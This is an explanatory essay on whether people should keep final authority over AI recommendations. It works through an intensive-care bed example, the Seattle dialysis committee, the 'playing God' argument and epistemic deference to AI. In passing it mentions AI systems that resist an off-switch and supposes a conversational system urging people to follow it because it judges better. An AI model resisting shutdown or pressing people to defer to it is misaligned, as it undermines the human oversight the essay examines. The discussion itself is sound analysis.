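# Human primacy in decisions: should people keep the final say over what an AI system recommends?

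## What does human primacy in decisions mean?

Human primacy is the principle that people, not AI systems, should hold final authority over decisions, or over certain kinds of decisions. It comes up wherever software that gives advice could also make the decision, such as in hospitals, courts, banks, hiring offices and armies. Its supporters disagree about how much it requires. Some want people to be able to switch a system off, while others want a person to make every decision that could change someone's life. The term doesn't refer to a single codified doctrine, and people disagree about it partly because they use it for different demands.

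### One bed and two patients

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Patient A is 30 years old and has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and a 60% chance without it. Patient B is 80 and has a 50% chance with the bed and a 10% chance without it. An AI system has estimated these chances from earlier patients' records, and the doctors on duty ask it who should get the bed.

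Suppose the hospital wants as many survivors as possible. If A gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If B gets it, the expected number is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. B should get the bed, because it would raise B's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and A's by only 20.

Now suppose the hospital wants to save as many years of life as possible, and that A would live another 50 years after surviving and B another 8. Giving the bed to A gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 expected life-years, while giving it to B gains 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so A should have it.

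Both answers use the same probabilities, and better prediction would not settle the matter either. Even if the bed took B from certain death to certain survival, the largest possible effect, B would gain 8 life-years, still fewer than A's 10.

Compromises are value choices too. The hospital could count each patient's expected years only up to a limit. With a limit of five years, B gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 and A gains 0.2 × 5 = 1, so B gets the bed. With a limit above 16 years, A gets it instead. The hospital can't determine from medical records whether 5 or 20 years is the right limit.

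So the recommendation "give the bed to B" contains a prediction and a value choice, but the doctors see only one line on a screen. A hospital board, for example, may have made the value choice openly by voting for a rule. A software supplier may have made it while writing the formula that scores the options. Or perhaps nobody made it deliberately, if the system learned to imitate earlier doctors.

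### The stages of a decision

"Final say" is vague until we divide the decision into stages, and the bed case has six. Setting the aim means settling on survivors, life-years or some mixture. Predicting means estimating the four survival probabilities and the two life expectancies. Recommending means applying the aim to those predictions and naming a patient. Choosing means committing the bed to A or B, and carrying out the choice means moving that patient into it. Reviewing means checking afterwards whether the choice was sound and whether the patient in the bed should keep it.

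A person or a machine can do the work at each stage, and people can hold authority at one stage without holding it at another. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a survey chapter on how people can keep control of AI systems, separate the power to define a system's goals from final authority over crucial choices, which includes the ability to reject or alter the system's output. A hospital board that adopts the survivors rule and then lets software assign the beds has set the goal but doesn't make the final choices. If a doctor instead approves recommendations from a system with a secret formula, the doctor has the final say over each assignment without control over the system's goal. It is far from obvious that people control more of what matters in the doctor's hospital, even though a person signs every assignment there.

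An AI system's role in a decision is usually described as advisory or authoritative. In an advisory role, the system gives information or a recommendation, and a person decides. In an authoritative role, the system's output settles what happens, by rule or in practice. A system that can settle outcomes without the formal right to do so has de facto authority. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter still approves the hire, but the system has already determined which candidates deserve attention.

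An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or stops its action. If the doctors in the bed case never override the system, it may have de facto authority, or they may agree with it every time. An observer therefore cannot tell from the override rate alone which role the system has.

Designers also classify systems by the person's role. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Under a human-in-command arrangement, people decide whether, where and within what limits to use a system, without reviewing each action.

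### From weapons to general principles

Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaigning organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and by 2014 the idea had become a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed a theory of it from work on moral responsibility. In their theory, the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the responsible person must own that mechanism. In the bed example, a good reason to change the allocation, such as a new test result, would have to change it, and some person would have to be accountable for the procedure as their own. The theory would not require anyone to approve each assignment.

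The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover AI in general. The 23 principles came from a conference organised by the institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Under principle 16, "Human Control", humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, aimed his complaint at other principles, but it also applies to this one. He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive, and people who cannot perceive what a system does are badly placed to decide whether it should continue.

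The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, sets seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is "human agency and oversight", which means that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and should be properly overseen. The guidelines list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to achieve this oversight. In July 2020 the group published a checklist that developers and users of AI could use to assess themselves.

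Those approaches don't settle whether a person must choose between A and B in the bed case. A hospital where a doctor approves each assignment could cite the 2019 guidelines and claim to have human oversight. So could a hospital where the software assigns beds unattended, within limits that the board has set.

### Three versions of the principle

Distinguishing three versions of human primacy makes the disagreement easier to follow. The first concerns delegation, the second reserves certain types of decision for people, and the third involves a person in every consequential decision.

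**Power over delegation.** In this version, people must keep the power to grant and withdraw delegation, but they may delegate whatever they choose. The Asilomar principle is of this kind. In the bed case, the system may not assign the bed unless someone with the authority to do so has given it that job. It also may not switch from counting survivors to counting life-years on its own initiative, or carry on after the hospital has withdrawn permission. It may give the bed to B at three in the morning with no doctor looking, provided the hospital agreed to that arrangement beforehand.

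For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers about principle 16. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told her it was unclear what would violate the principle, since people build AI systems and so have in some sense delegated whatever those systems decide. He took the principle to require that people consciously decide which decisions machines make. In his example, the person controlling a walking robot does not decide where each foot lands, but has agreed to let the robot decide that.

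Greene raises a harder problem about systems that act flexibly: "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that murder is forbidden. The instruction "allocate the beds well" also has unspoken conditions, such as not discharging a third patient too early to free up space, so a hospital can have the formal power to delegate without knowing what it has delegated.

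Withdrawal can be difficult as well. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that people had in many ways already surrendered control in areas such as stock trading and running power grids, because they cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of those systems. A right to take back the allocation of beds is of little use to a hospital whose staff no longer know how to do it. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls for an off-switch that lets people shut powerful systems down immediately and for a ban on building systems that resist it, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). After a shutdown, the hospital would still need somebody who can allocate beds.

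A **reserved decision** is a type of decision that a rule forbids people to delegate to a machine. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" for government: decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgment in context. People must make these decisions "regardless of technical capability", even if a machine has a record of better results. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, contains a similar rule. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that, under the Recommendation, life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI systems. The Recommendation dates from 23 November 2021 and is non-binding, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*.

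If life and death decisions are reserved for humans, the system may predict and recommend, but it may not choose between A and B. The wording of the rule determines whether the hospital board could comply by adopting a formula in January and letting the software apply it in June. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* requires a human to be "present in the act of deciding" each individual case and accountable for the decision, so a vote five months earlier would not be enough. UNESCO's rule that such decisions should not be "ceded" is looser, and its phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions.

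The list of decisions reserved for people is hard to draw up. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Conn also interviewed, would not demand meaningful human control over everything and thought the amount needed depends on the kind of decision. Liu and Xu grade decisions by risk. They would let AI handle data entry alone, have it propose decisions under mandatory human supervision in content moderation, and restrict it to a supporting role with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. Deciding who gets the bed would rank at the top of any such scale. But most lists would not include the estimate that B has a 10% chance without the bed, and a wrong estimate can lose B the bed just as a wrong choice can. Taken literally, "irreversible consequences" also covers a great many small acts that nobody would reserve.

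**A person in every consequential decision.** *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for "a genuine human-in-the-loop" in all consequential decisions that affect people's rights and well-being, including those in health care, credit, employment and criminal justice. In the bed case, this forbids the system to choose between A and B. A person would also have to decide which patients are candidates for the bed, when its previous occupant can leave, and where the patient who is not chosen goes instead, because each of these decisions can change who lives. The same work then weakens the demand by asking that humans keep "final say or review". A review the next morning may improve the hospital's practice, but it comes too late to help the patient who did not get the bed.

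*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) surveyed people about AI agents at work, and 95% said that a human must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision. Their examples of critical decisions included spending above a set limit, choosing suppliers and anything that affects employees. In the same survey, 86% wanted a human to keep ultimate authority and be able to intervene, override the agent or disengage it. These results are evidence of what people at work want from business software, but they don't show which hospital decisions the same people would want a human to control, or whether the person confirming a decision would catch mistakes.

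Some supporters see the demand as temporary. John Havens, who then directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that humans need to be in the loop until systems can show that leaving them out is beneficial more often than not. Supporters of any of the three versions can disagree about this. Havens's view would one day let the machine assign the bed if its record were good enough, while *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* holds that no record could be.

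A hospital that meets the stricter demands may still fail the looser one. If a doctor personally gives the bed to B on the advice of a system whose formula nobody at the hospital has seen, the doctor has made the reserved decision and has been in the loop. Whether the objective was "human-chosen", as the Asilomar principle requires, depends on whether the supplier's engineers count as the relevant humans. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) raises the same issue of whose agency is at stake in discussing a joint statement of 16 November 2026, in which two advisory groups of the European Commission called for "meaningful human oversight".

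No authority has settled on one of these versions or a name for it. Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and that different actors use different terms to stress their own priorities. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as quoted in Lopez's *MAGNIFICA HUMANITAS ENCYCLICAL ON HUMAN INTELLIGENCE*, refers to "the primacy of the human person" and calls for human intelligence to determine the use and limits of technology. This is closest to power over delegation, but it does not specify who should make individual decisions, such as assigning a hospital bed.

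Recent statements focus on the word "meaningful". The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, says the committee wants a reviewer with enough information and independence to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The doctor with the free bed would then have to know that the system counts survivors, not life-years, be free to give the bed to A anyway, and have time to do so.

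## What does the charge of playing God add?

When software helps choose which patient gets a hospital's last intensive-care bed, some people object that this is playing God. The phrase is nearly always an accusation, and it means taking a power that belongs to God, literally or figuratively. Critics were using it against doctors and lay committees decades before software could recommend a patient for a bed, even though it sounds like a reason to leave such decisions to people. They have used it to make at least three different complaints.

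### Trespass, selection and pretence

One complaint is that people have trespassed on territory that belongs to God or to nature. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* quotes Clive Hamilton, who defines playing God as crossing into a domain of control beyond people's "rightful place". In the same work, Laura Hartman breaks the argument into three steps: God alone may perform certain tasks, people who take them on do wrong, and bad consequences will probably follow. The religious version can omit the last step. According to *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, supporters of this version want people to stay out of forbidden parts of the natural world whatever the likely consequences, and critics raised it against recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

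If playing God means trespass, the charge fits gene editing better than it fits deciding which patient gets a hospital bed. Anyone who accepts ventilators has already accepted a large interference with the course of nature, and giving the ventilator to patient B interferes no more than giving it to patient A.

A second complaint is about selection, or deciding who lives when not everyone can. If this is wrong, it is wrong because of the power one person holds over another.

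The remaining complaint is that someone playing God acts as if their power, knowledge and goodness had no limits. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* describes a secular version of this complaint, a warning against the arrogance that the ancient Greeks called hubris, but concedes that it is not a decisive argument against genetic modification.

"Playing God" can mean deciding who lives, claiming to know whose life matters more, or trespassing on God's domain. A hospital that assigned a life-saving bed by lottery would still be deciding who lives, but without claiming to know whose life mattered more. A biologist who makes a fish glow in a sealed tank may be trespassing, but sends nobody to their death. An objector who doesn't say which complaint is meant can win agreement to one and then use it to support another. *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics* reports a similar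 criticism, that speakers can use the phrase as rhetoric while leaving their moral principle unstated.

### The Seattle committee

The best-known case of selection comes from Seattle in the early 1960s. Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine, had devised a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm and let staff connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Shana Alexander (1962) described in LIFE magazine how the city rationed the treatment. Kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year, and doctors considered one in 50 of them suitable for treatment. It cost $15,000 per patient a year, and the Seattle centre planned to have ten patients by the end of 1962.

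A board of physicians screened the candidates first, and then a committee of seven chose among those who were left. The committee members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The county medical society had appointed them, and they served anonymously and without pay. On the doctors' advice, they excluded children and anyone over 45. They added a rule that candidates must live in the state of Washington, because its taxpayers had funded the research. They also weighed income, number of dependants, education, occupation, emotional stability and "future potential".

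Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places. A housewife from Walla Walla was at a disadvantage because her husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best educations. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader reasoned that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six, and the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. The committee picked an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman, John Myers.

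The accusation appears twice in Alexander's article, both times about people. She explained that the medical society wanted the public to share the burden, since otherwise society would be forcing the doctors alone "to play God". Myers, who owed his life to the committee, said of its job, "It's like trying to play God." The committee's minister felt he had no right to make these decisions, and its banker didn't really think he had the right to choose A and not B. At their first meeting, the members had seriously discussed drawing straws.

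*Magic Moments*, a page by the centre's successor, Northwest Kidney Centers, uses the nickname "The God Committee" and says many historians credit the dilemma with the birth of modern bioethics. The committee became unnecessary after Congress made patients with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the public insurance programme, in 1972. More recently, three physicians writing in the medical journal JAMA compared today's transplant selection committees to the Seattle one, as OpenNotes' *JAMA viewpoint calls for greater transparency in organ transplant selection committees* reports. They want patients and families to take part in the decision.

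People have responded to the complaint about selection by proposing a lottery, funding more treatment and demanding openness. They did not suggest putting a human in charge, because humans were already making the selections.

### Mizrahi's argument

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* (2020), tried to turn the pretence complaint into an argument that people can test. He starts from the traditional idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a being would never lose control of a technology, would foresee everything it led to and would never abuse it. People who play God act as if the same were true of them. The argument doesn't require God to exist, since human beings are limited either way. It runs:

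1. Morally speaking, we should not play God.
2. Using technology T amounts to playing God.
3. So, morally speaking, we should not use T.

To find out whether the second premise holds, Mizrahi poses three critical questions:

- Could T get out of human control?
- Could T have consequences that people don't foresee?
- Could people misuse or abuse T?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument. It is also defeasible, so further evidence can overturn the conclusion even when the premises are true. Mizrahi explains the conclusion as meaning that people should hold off until they better understand how the technology could go seriously wrong, which is milder than the ban its wording suggests.

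Mizrahi's main example is lethal autonomous weapons, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres described as having the power to select targets and take lives "without human involvement". Mizrahi separates the danger that such a weapon goes rogue from the danger that someone hacks it. He doesn't answer the questions he raises about these weapons, but he works through one combination of answers. If the weapons could escape control and have unforeseen consequences but nobody could misuse them, the argument would be "pretty strong", and the effort should go into safety engineering rather than laws against abuse.

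Mizrahi also gives a longer version of the argument, which can conflict with his counting rule. In this version, using T amounts to playing God if T could escape control, *and* have unforeseen consequences, *and* be open to misuse. A single "no" therefore leaves the second premise without support, whereas under the counting rule two yeses out of three still make a pretty strong case. The counting rule is more useful, but it gives every yes the same weight, even though a remote chance of misuse should count for less than a likely loss of control.

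### The three questions at the bedside

Suppose the system recommends giving the intensive-care bed to B, because the bed would raise B's chance of survival by more than A's.

A doctor can refuse the system's recommendation, so it can't get out of control as a weapon might, but the hospital can still lose some control without noticing. Suppose the hospital counts life-years up to a limit of 10 per patient, which puts B ahead of A. If the supplier then sends an update that raises the limit to 20, A moves ahead without anyone at the hospital deciding that it should.

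The decision could also have unforeseen consequences. The estimate that B has a 10% chance without the bed comes from earlier patients who didn't get one. If doctors had mostly withheld beds from elderly patients who were already dying, that estimate would be too low for B. If B's real chance without the bed were 35%, the bed would add only 15 percentage points for B and 20 for A, so a hospital that wanted the most survivors would be wrong to choose B.

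A manager could misuse the formula by making it favour patients whose insurers pay more, and a doctor could misuse it by entering falsely poor readings to move a patient up the list.

That makes three yeses, so on Mizrahi's count the case against the system is as strong as it can be. But antibiotics also get three yeses. Resistant bacteria spread beyond anyone's control, drugs turn out to have side effects nobody predicted, and doctors prescribe them to people who don't need them. Hardly anyone concludes that hospitals should stop using antibiotics. Mizrahi's questions are about what could go wrong, and almost any technology could go wrong in all three ways. A hospital also needs to know how likely each failure is, how bad it would be, and whether the alternative is any better.

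The alternative matters because holding back also harms people. If nobody gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 1.1 if B gets it. Mizrahi discusses omissions only in a footnote, asking whether declining to modify disease-carrying mosquitoes could count as playing God. He sets the deeper question aside and follows common usage, in which letting nature take its course doesn't count. By that standard, the charge would apply to doctors who used the bed but not to doctors who left it empty.

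After the first four patients, Scribner's team in Seattle accepted nobody new for 13 months while it dealt with tubes that clotted, wore out or became infected. This pause is roughly what Mizrahi recommends, and it may well have been right, since Alexander reports that the same treatment had led less carefully selected patients to pray for death. But other doctors pleaded for places throughout, and people with end-stage kidney disease could not wait 13 months.

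### Does the phrase add anything to risk assessment?

The philosopher John Weckert thinks the charge of playing God is "redundant" from a secular point of view. In a 2016 essay that Mizrahi quotes at length, Weckert says that playing God amounts to extending our control so far that we no longer have the knowledge or capacity to decide competently. If that argument rests entirely on an act's consequences, mentioning God adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis or the precautionary principle.

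Mizrahi replies that his argument differs from an argument from bad consequences in two ways. An argument from consequences needs a causal premise, that doing one thing will bring about another, while his compares the concept of God with the limits of human beings. His conclusion is also moral, while the conclusion of a standard argument from consequences is only about what serves people's goals. He illustrates the second difference with two plane-crash survivors on an island without food. One may have a practical reason to kill and eat the other, but doing so would still be morally wrong.

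The reply gives the charge little support, because the three questions still make sense without God and still concern bad outcomes: losing control, being caught out, and abuse. To answer any of them about the bed, the hospital has to look at causes, such as how a software update would affect the ranking. Risk assessors also don't have to consider only their own goals. They can, and often do, count deaths among strangers as a moral reason against a technology.

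Members of the public who make the charge of playing God may also be assessing risk. People pressed by researchers to explain this objection to synthetic biology often mention distinct, quantifiable risks, according to *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*. It is still unclear whether those risks are the real reason for the objection or a justification that comes afterwards.

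A better answer to Weckert does not depend on consequences. Simons (2022), in *Playing God Symbolic Arguments Against Technology*, discusses the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who object to genetic engineering because it challenges values such as autonomy and humility, regardless of its effects on health. A similar worry in the hospital would be that staff come to treat ranking patients as routine optimisation and stop feeling that anything is at stake. The charge of playing God adds a modest but real concern that a cost-benefit table could leave out, though a hospital could have the same problem with a paper scoring sheet.

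### What people condemn as playing God

In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) report seven studies of this attitude with participants in the United States, which they believe were the first systematic research on it. In the first study, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and a different 82 people rated how morally acceptable each procedure was. Procedures rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50.

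Next, 365 people rated four practices on both scales. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. The sense that someone was playing God was more closely associated with disapproval for vaccination than for drones, presumably because people who object to the drones have plenty of other reasons.

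Waytz and Young then built a seven-statement scale of aversion to playing God. People with higher scores gave less to the National Science Foundation in a budgeting task. In another study, they gave less of a 30-cent bonus to stem cell research. They also gave less to a charity for genetically modified "golden rice", although the instructions described the rice as the better remedy for vitamin A deficiency. Scores were weakly related to both donations (standardised coefficients of −0.13), and the relationship with the rice donation was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for ideology, religiosity and belief in God.

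Waytz and Young's study of novelty has the most relevant result for new medical software. They told 494 people about an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, participants rated the new procedure as more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). The differences are small, but both favour the riskier procedure, whereas a warning about danger should count against it.

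A follow-up with 903 people found the same pattern for science but not for law. Participants thought a new way of sentencing drug offenders was no more like playing God than the established way, and they found it more acceptable. Waytz and Young had predicted this, because people already see the law as a human domain. None of the studies tested AI triage, and it's hard to guess which pattern it would follow, because choosing between A and B is both a medical decision and a ruling between two claimants.

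In the last study, people wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, or about cooking a meal, and then rated the 19 procedures. The two groups who wrote about playing God found the procedures more acceptable, with average ratings of 4.06 and 4.04, against 3.82 for the cooking group. Waytz and Young excluded anyone who couldn't think of an example, which removed more people from the playing-God groups than from the cooking group, though they report that this doesn't explain the result. If they are right, the accusation loses force as people get used to the idea of playing God. Hospital staff might hear it often in the first month of a new system and rarely after a year, even if the system is no safer.

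One of the seven statements on their scale is "some domains should be governed by a non-human authority rather than by humans". Participants were surely thinking of God, not software. Even so, a high score means wanting people to have less control, while human primacy is the demand that people keep control.

### A theological case and a secular defence

According to *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, theologians don't accuse synthetic biology of playing God, and secular critics are more likely to. Mizrahi cites the theologian Ted Peters, who finds no place for the argument in Christian theology. Some theologians hold that God made human beings as co-creators.

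Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. The title of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The concern is to protect people rather than to place parts of creation off limits, and it fits the call Lopez quotes for human intelligence to set technology's limits.

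A believer can argue from this that people have a place of their own, below God and above their tools, and can leave it in either direction. A hospital claims too much if it acts as though its formula measured what a life is worth, and too little if it lets the formula make decisions its staff ought to make. *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality*, from the Catholic newspaper Our Sunday Visitor, supports the concern about claiming too much. It says that building powerful technology is not in itself playing God, and quotes the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, for whom playing God consists in "occupying a role we cannot fill".

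This argument is better than the one from trespass, because it explains what goes wrong without declaring medicine off limits. But it has difficulty with scarcity. Perhaps nobody is fit to choose between A and B, but somebody has to choose as long as there is only one bed. If the seven people in Seattle had all declined on Vukov's grounds, the choice would have gone back to the doctors, who were no more fit to make it.

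Defenders of such power can answer the trespass complaint with a question the philosopher Gordon Graham asked in a passage that Mizrahi quotes. If there is no God, how could people usurp God's function? Defenders can also point out that leaving a power unused leaves the outcome to the disease, not to anyone wiser. Hospital staff expected Myers to die within hours on Christmas morning 1961, but eleven months later he was back at his desk. Refusing to choose among patients would have spared everyone responsibility for the choice, but it would have let him die. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, discussing Waytz and Young's results in Nautilus, asked whether aversion to playing God might be an obstacle to scientific and technological progress, and in a case like Myers's it would have been.

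The defence justifies having and using the machine, but not every way of choosing who gets it. The lawyer on the Seattle committee said the rejected patients would have died with or without the committee. That is true of them as a group, since there were too few places, but the chemist might have lived if the members had cared less about church work and more about education.

### Who would be playing God?

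If a hospital follows the recommendation and B gets the bed, the accusation could fall on the system, its builder or the doctor.

The charge of playing God is least convincing when aimed at the AI system itself. For Mizrahi, playing God means pretending to have powers that one lacks, and an allocation program that multiplies probabilities by years isn't pretending anything. A conversational system might produce the sentence "follow me, because I judge better than you do", which is at least a claim to superior knowledge. But the claim has no effect until somebody believes it, and the people who built and deployed the system are the ones who can be asked to justify it.

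The charge of playing God fits the builder better. Whoever limits how many life-years the system can count decides between patients like A and patients like B without meeting either. A supplier with 500 client hospitals makes that choice for all of them, while the Seattle committee allocated ten places.

The doctor who moves B into the bed also decides who lives, however good the advice was. This involves no pretence if the doctor knows that the 10% is a rough estimate and that the formula reflects somebody's values. But a doctor who treats the system's output as infallible is pretending that the system has an authority it lacks.

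When several people share a decision, each can feel that someone else is making it. In Seattle the physicians had already turned away some candidates before the committee met, and the committee knew the rest only by number. The surgeon said he slept better after deciding one of these cases than after deciding one of his own. When the members planned to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to report on candidates, Alexander asked whether those three would be making the real choice. The same question arises when a doctor relies on a program's report.

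### Caution for whom?

Mizrahi's argument rests on the limits of human beings, so it is hardly a reason to trust them more. If the hospital replaced the software with a panel of doctors, the answers to the same three questions would also be yes. The panel could escape the hospital's control if it worked in secret, as the Seattle committee largely did. Its rules could have consequences that its members didn't foresee. The Seattle rule on residence eliminated the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state, and the lawyer said that the members hadn't known this when they adopted the rule. The members could also abuse their position by favouring people like themselves, and nobody outside would know.

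Some differences between the panel and the software favor the panel, and others favor the software. A mistake in one supplier's software affects every hospital that uses it, while 500 panels would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. But a hospital can publish a formula and run it on last year's patients to see whom it would have chosen. It can't do that with a panel that decides on a "virtually intuitive basis", as the state official admitted his own committee did.

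The charge of playing God does support caution about anyone who holds this kind of power: try the method on a small scale first, publish the criteria, check the estimates against what happens to patients, and keep the ability to stop. A hospital could meet or fail all of these conditions whether software or a doctor makes the choice. The charge therefore doesn't show that a doctor should choose between A and B. That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that doctors choose better or that the hospital owes both patients a human decision.

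## When does advice become a decision?

A hospital that wants a doctor to choose between patients A and B needs a way to tell whether the doctor is really choosing. A signature under "give the bed to B" is poor evidence. Even when the software officially only gives advice, one doctor may sign after looking at the estimates, thinking about both patients and agreeing, while another may sign with ninety seconds to decide, no access to the estimates and a manager who counts disagreements.

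### Authority over belief and authority over action

Philosophers distinguish epistemic authority, which an expert has over what other people should believe, from practical authority, which is an official's power to settle what people do. Suppose a weather forecaster tells a harbour master that a storm is coming, and the harbour master closes the port. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, nobody has any reason to go on believing it, but the port stays closed until somebody with the power to reopen it does so. Knowing a lot about storms may be a reason to make someone harbour master, but it doesn't by itself give them the power to close the port.

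In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) borrows Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. Roughly, a source is an authority for a person in some field if it is in a substantially better position than they are in that field, it can and will help them find out what they want to know, and they correctly believe this about it. A junior doctor can therefore be an authority for a patient but not for a consultant. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, because he thinks reliability and a superior position are what matter, and he doesn't require the source to have beliefs or to want to communicate them.

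A system could be an authority on B's chance of surviving without the bed but not on whether saving more lives matters more than saving more years of life. A doctor who accepts its estimate that B has a 10% chance without the bed is relying on its expertise in prediction. If the doctor also gives B the bed because of that expertise, the doctor has let the system determine both the action and the value choice built into its formula.

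Practical authority can be formal or de facto. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper on workplace design, takes this distinction from organisational economics, where de facto authority is called real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in 1997 how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A boss has the right to reject any proposal but knows little about the options, while a subordinate knows a lot about them. If the boss expects the subordinate's proposals to be better than doing nothing, the boss will approve them, and the subordinate ends up in control without anyone breaking a rule.

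Espinal Maya links an AI system's superior information to formal authority and the worker's feel for context to real authority. On Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, it should be the other way round, because superior information would give the system real authority as long as the worker can't check what it proposes.

### Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

Suppose a doctor knows that a system predicts survival better than she does. She could replace her own opinion with the system's prediction, or she could count the prediction as strong evidence alongside her own opinion. In the first case, she treats the prediction as a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces her own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea for practical authority. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator have to act on the ruling, and can't just add it to the arguments they came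 in with. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief, and Lange calls the version for machines AI Preemptionism.

The case for full deference is the track-record argument. If an authority reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and deferring only partly will make you less accurate.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each predict whether 100 patients would survive the week without intensive care. The system is right for 90 patients and the doctor for 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 patients, with the system right for 27 (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and the doctor for 7 (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). If the doctor always adopts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets only 80 right: the 63 patients they both got right, plus 17 of the 34.

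On the total-evidence view, the system's answer is a contributory reason, which she weighs together with everything else she knows. By their track records, the odds are 9 to 1 that the system is right and 7 to 3 that she is. When the two conflict, the combined odds are 27 to 7 in the system's favour, so she should side with it every time rather than split the difference. If she knows only the two verdicts and the two track records, weighing the system's answer leads to the same result as replacing her own with it.

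They differ when she knows something about a particular patient that the system doesn't. Suppose that in 5 of the 34 disagreements she has seen a test result that never reached the system, and that she is right in 4 of those 5. If she overrides the system only in those cases, she gains four correct answers and loses one, finishing with 93. A strict pre-emptionist would have her ignore the test results, which would leave her at 90. But she gains only if she can tell which cases to override. If she feels that she has special knowledge in all 34 and overrides the system every time, she gets 70.

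### Lange's objections to pre-emption

Lange raises three objections to pre-emption by AI. Philosophers had already raised all three against human authorities, but he thinks they are more serious when the authority is a machine.

Lange worries that people will defer uncritically. Any authority can miss a reason that a layperson has, such as the test result. When a system's workings are hidden and its record is excellent, users may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and Lange expects them to see it as infallible.

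Another worry is entrenchment, because someone who has learned to trust a bad authority has trouble finding out that it is bad. People can sometimes catch a human expert hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange says that AI systems show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning, and may also control what their users see. This description fits a scoring tool better than a conversational system, which will give doubts and reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be the ones that led to its answer.

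Lange also objects that pre-emption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A human expert can usually give them other grounds instead. But a doctor who drops her clinical reasoning in favour of an AI system's unexplained diagnosis believes it without understanding why.

A pre-emptionist can fairly reply that the first two worries are about people who trust a source more than its record warrants, while pre-emption is meant to apply only to sources that deserve it. The objection about lost grounds is harder to answer if the doctor needs to understand the case, though a patient who needs a bed tonight may care more about the 20 extra correct answers.

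### Four conditions and a default

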